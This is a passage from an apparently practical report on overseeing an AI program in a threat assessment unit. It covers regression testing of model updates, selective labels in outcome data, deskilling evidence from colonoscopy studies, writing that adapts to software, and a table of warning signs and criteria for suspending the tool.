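The unit should also rerun a fixed test whenever the model, the instructions or the kind of document changes. Suppose it keeps 500 entries with agreed codes, and an update lowers the number the program gets right from 460 to 448, or from 92% to about 90%. Comparing the two versions entry by entry might show that the update gets 20 entries wrong that the old version got right, and 8 right that the old version got wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. If most of the 20 concern weapons, the unit should reject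 the update even though overall accuracy has fallen only slightly. Since a model's answers can vary between runs, the unit should run both versions several times. The people who write the instructions should not see the test entries, or they will tune the program to pass the test.

### Why outcomes are hard to learn from

Because the unit acts on its ratings, it changes how many of the people rated dangerous go on to hurt anyone. Counting those people is therefore a simple but unreliable test of the ratings. Suppose the unit assesses 1,000 people and visits the 100 with the worst ratings. Without a visit, ten of the 100 would have committed an assault, and the visits prevent eight of the ten from doing so. Of the other 900, 18 commit an assault, so the assault rate is 2% in both groups.

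| Invented example | Visited (100 people) | Not visited (900 people) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Would commit an assault if left alone | 10% | 2% |
| Do commit one | 2% | 2% |
| Commit one that the unit hears about | 2% | 0.7% |

The ratings picked out people with five times the usual risk. In the second row they look worthless because the visits worked. In the third row they look useful again, but only because the unit lost touch with most of the people it did not visit and learned of 6 of the 18 assaults. A supplier who retrained the program on either set of results would give it false information about the people the unit visited.

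In court the same difficulty is called the selective labels problem. As with the prisoners refused parole in Pennsylvania, nobody learns how people would have behaved if the judge had not demanded cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, get round part of this with a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which chance decided whether a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation. The judge's errors are:

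errors = people released who offended + (everyone who would have behaved if released − people released who behaved)

Nobody knows how many people in each group, B, would not have offended if released. Because cases were assigned to the two groups at random, B should be about the same in both, so it cancels out when we subtract one group's errors from the other's. An error is either releasing someone who offends or detaining someone who would not have offended. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, and 700 people are released in each. Without the tool, 100 of the 700 offend and 600 do not, so the errors are 100 + (B − 600). With the tool, 80 offend and 620 do not, so the errors are 80 + (B − 620). The tool has prevented 40 errors, whatever B is.

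In the trial, the judge went against the tool's recommendation in about 30% of cases without seeing it and in about 24% when shown it. The recommendations therefore had some influence, but they did not measurably reduce the judge's error rate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, largely because it recommended bail for people who would have behaved without bail. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial covered a single judge. Even so, the result is a useful warning to managers who treat falling override rates as progress.

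A threat assessment unit may be unwilling to withhold information at random from a case that looks dangerous. It can still reread cases that fell just below the threshold and, if the law allows, check court and hospital records a year later for a random sample of the people it took no action on. The records will show too few attacks to analyse statistically, but they may reveal assaults, threats and arrests that the unit would otherwise never hear about.

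### Whether people lose the skill

An assessor who relies on the program for a year may become worse at reading a file without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI but used it only on some days. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies done without the AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

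This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme for bowel cancer on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each examination took. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which would be expected if those rates had been partly luck. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall.

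With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, still a lower rate than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had already lost some of their skill. But a change in patients or workload could produce the same pattern.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of patients before the AI period and in 30.0% after it. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so both results could be right if the skill returns once doctors stop using AI completely.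 The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss, because the 95% interval for the change in experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise.

New staff may never acquire the skill in the first place. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those who had used an AI assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The article also describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and, when it was taken away, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

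The unit can guard against both problems by having every assessor code one file a month without the program. The results also show how well assessors currently code unaided, which the unit will need to know if it ever has to switch the program off.

### Writing for the machine

People also write documents differently once they know that software reads them. A social worker who knows that the word "violence" raises a family's score may write "incident" about a family they trust and "violence" about one they want a colleague to visit. Both notes could be truthful, but the program would no longer be measuring the same thing in each.

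Notes can change even when no one is trying to influence the score. In the Colorado trial, teams that could see the score wrote different notes about their discussions, apparently with more about family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances. The score did not use the notes, so the teams cannot have been trying to influence it. Seeing the score probably drew their attention to different facts, perhaps for the better, but a program developed on the older notes would have had to process a new kind of text.

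Software that drafts text changes the record more directly. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers an experiment in which physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading patients' messages and sent longer replies. They made substantive edits but kept the drafts' pleasantries. If a drafting tool wrongly records a history of violence and nobody deletes the error, another program may later count it as evidence. The unit should label machine-written passages and leave them out of its counts.

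The people being assessed may also change their behaviour. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method requires that arrested people not know whether the judge saw a recommendation, because knowing could directly affect what they do. Outside a trial, such secrecy is hard to maintain and often unlawful. A man who learns that the member's office searches its post for "rifle" can write "the thing at my brother's" instead. Others, who have no plan to hurt anyone, may stop writing about their anger, and the office would lose its best source of information about them. A fall in flagged messages can therefore mean fewer threats or better-hidden ones. Comparing the count with a record that letter-writers do not control, such as the receptionist's log of incidents, can help staff tell which has happened.

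### When to suspend the tool

Before coming to rely on the program, the unit should write its criteria for suspending it and name someone who can do so the same day. It also has to decide what to do when test results are inconclusive. Suppose reviewers must catch at least 70% of planted errors, and they catch 30 of 50. The confidence interval of 45% to 74% includes 70%, so the result does not prove that they fell short. For spelling mistakes in a transcript, the unit could reasonably wait for more evidence. For weapons and questions about someone's movements, it should suspend the program unless it can show that the checks meet the standard.

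During a suspension, the unit can hide the codes and scores but keep the transcripts and the keyword search, while assessors read the most urgent files in full. It should also reopen cases decided since the program last passed its test, starting with those it closed.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch too few planted errors | Too many files, habit, or planted errors that have become harder | Cut caseloads and retrain. Suspend codes for dangerous indicators until the catch rate recovers |
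| An assessor almost never overrides the program | An accurate program, or no checking | Look at the assessor's results on planted errors. If they are poor, have someone else reread the cases |
| Overrides rise suddenly | A changed model, a new kind of document, or new staff | Read the logged reasons and rerun the fixed test. Suspend if the program fails it |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | An automatic update | Suspend at once, or return to the old version, until the new one passes the test |
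| A sample of unflagged messages contains a serious threat | A gap in the definitions, or new wording | Search all open files for similar messages. Stop closing cases on the program's results until it passes a new test |
| Flags fall sharply | Missing files, writers who have adapted, or fewer threats | Check that all the documents arrived, then compare with other records. Suspend if the cause is a fault |
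| Errors are much more common for one group | Dialect, poor transcripts, or too few test cases from that group | Have people read that group's files in full. Suspend for everyone if there are too many to read |
| Assessors do worse on files they code unaided | Lost practice, heavier workload, or harder files | Increase unaided work. Bring in experienced staff before any planned suspension |
| Someone is badly hurt after the program found little | Evidence it missed, evidence a person dismissed, or nothing in the file to find | Preserve the logs and trace what happened. Suspend if the same fault could affect open cases |
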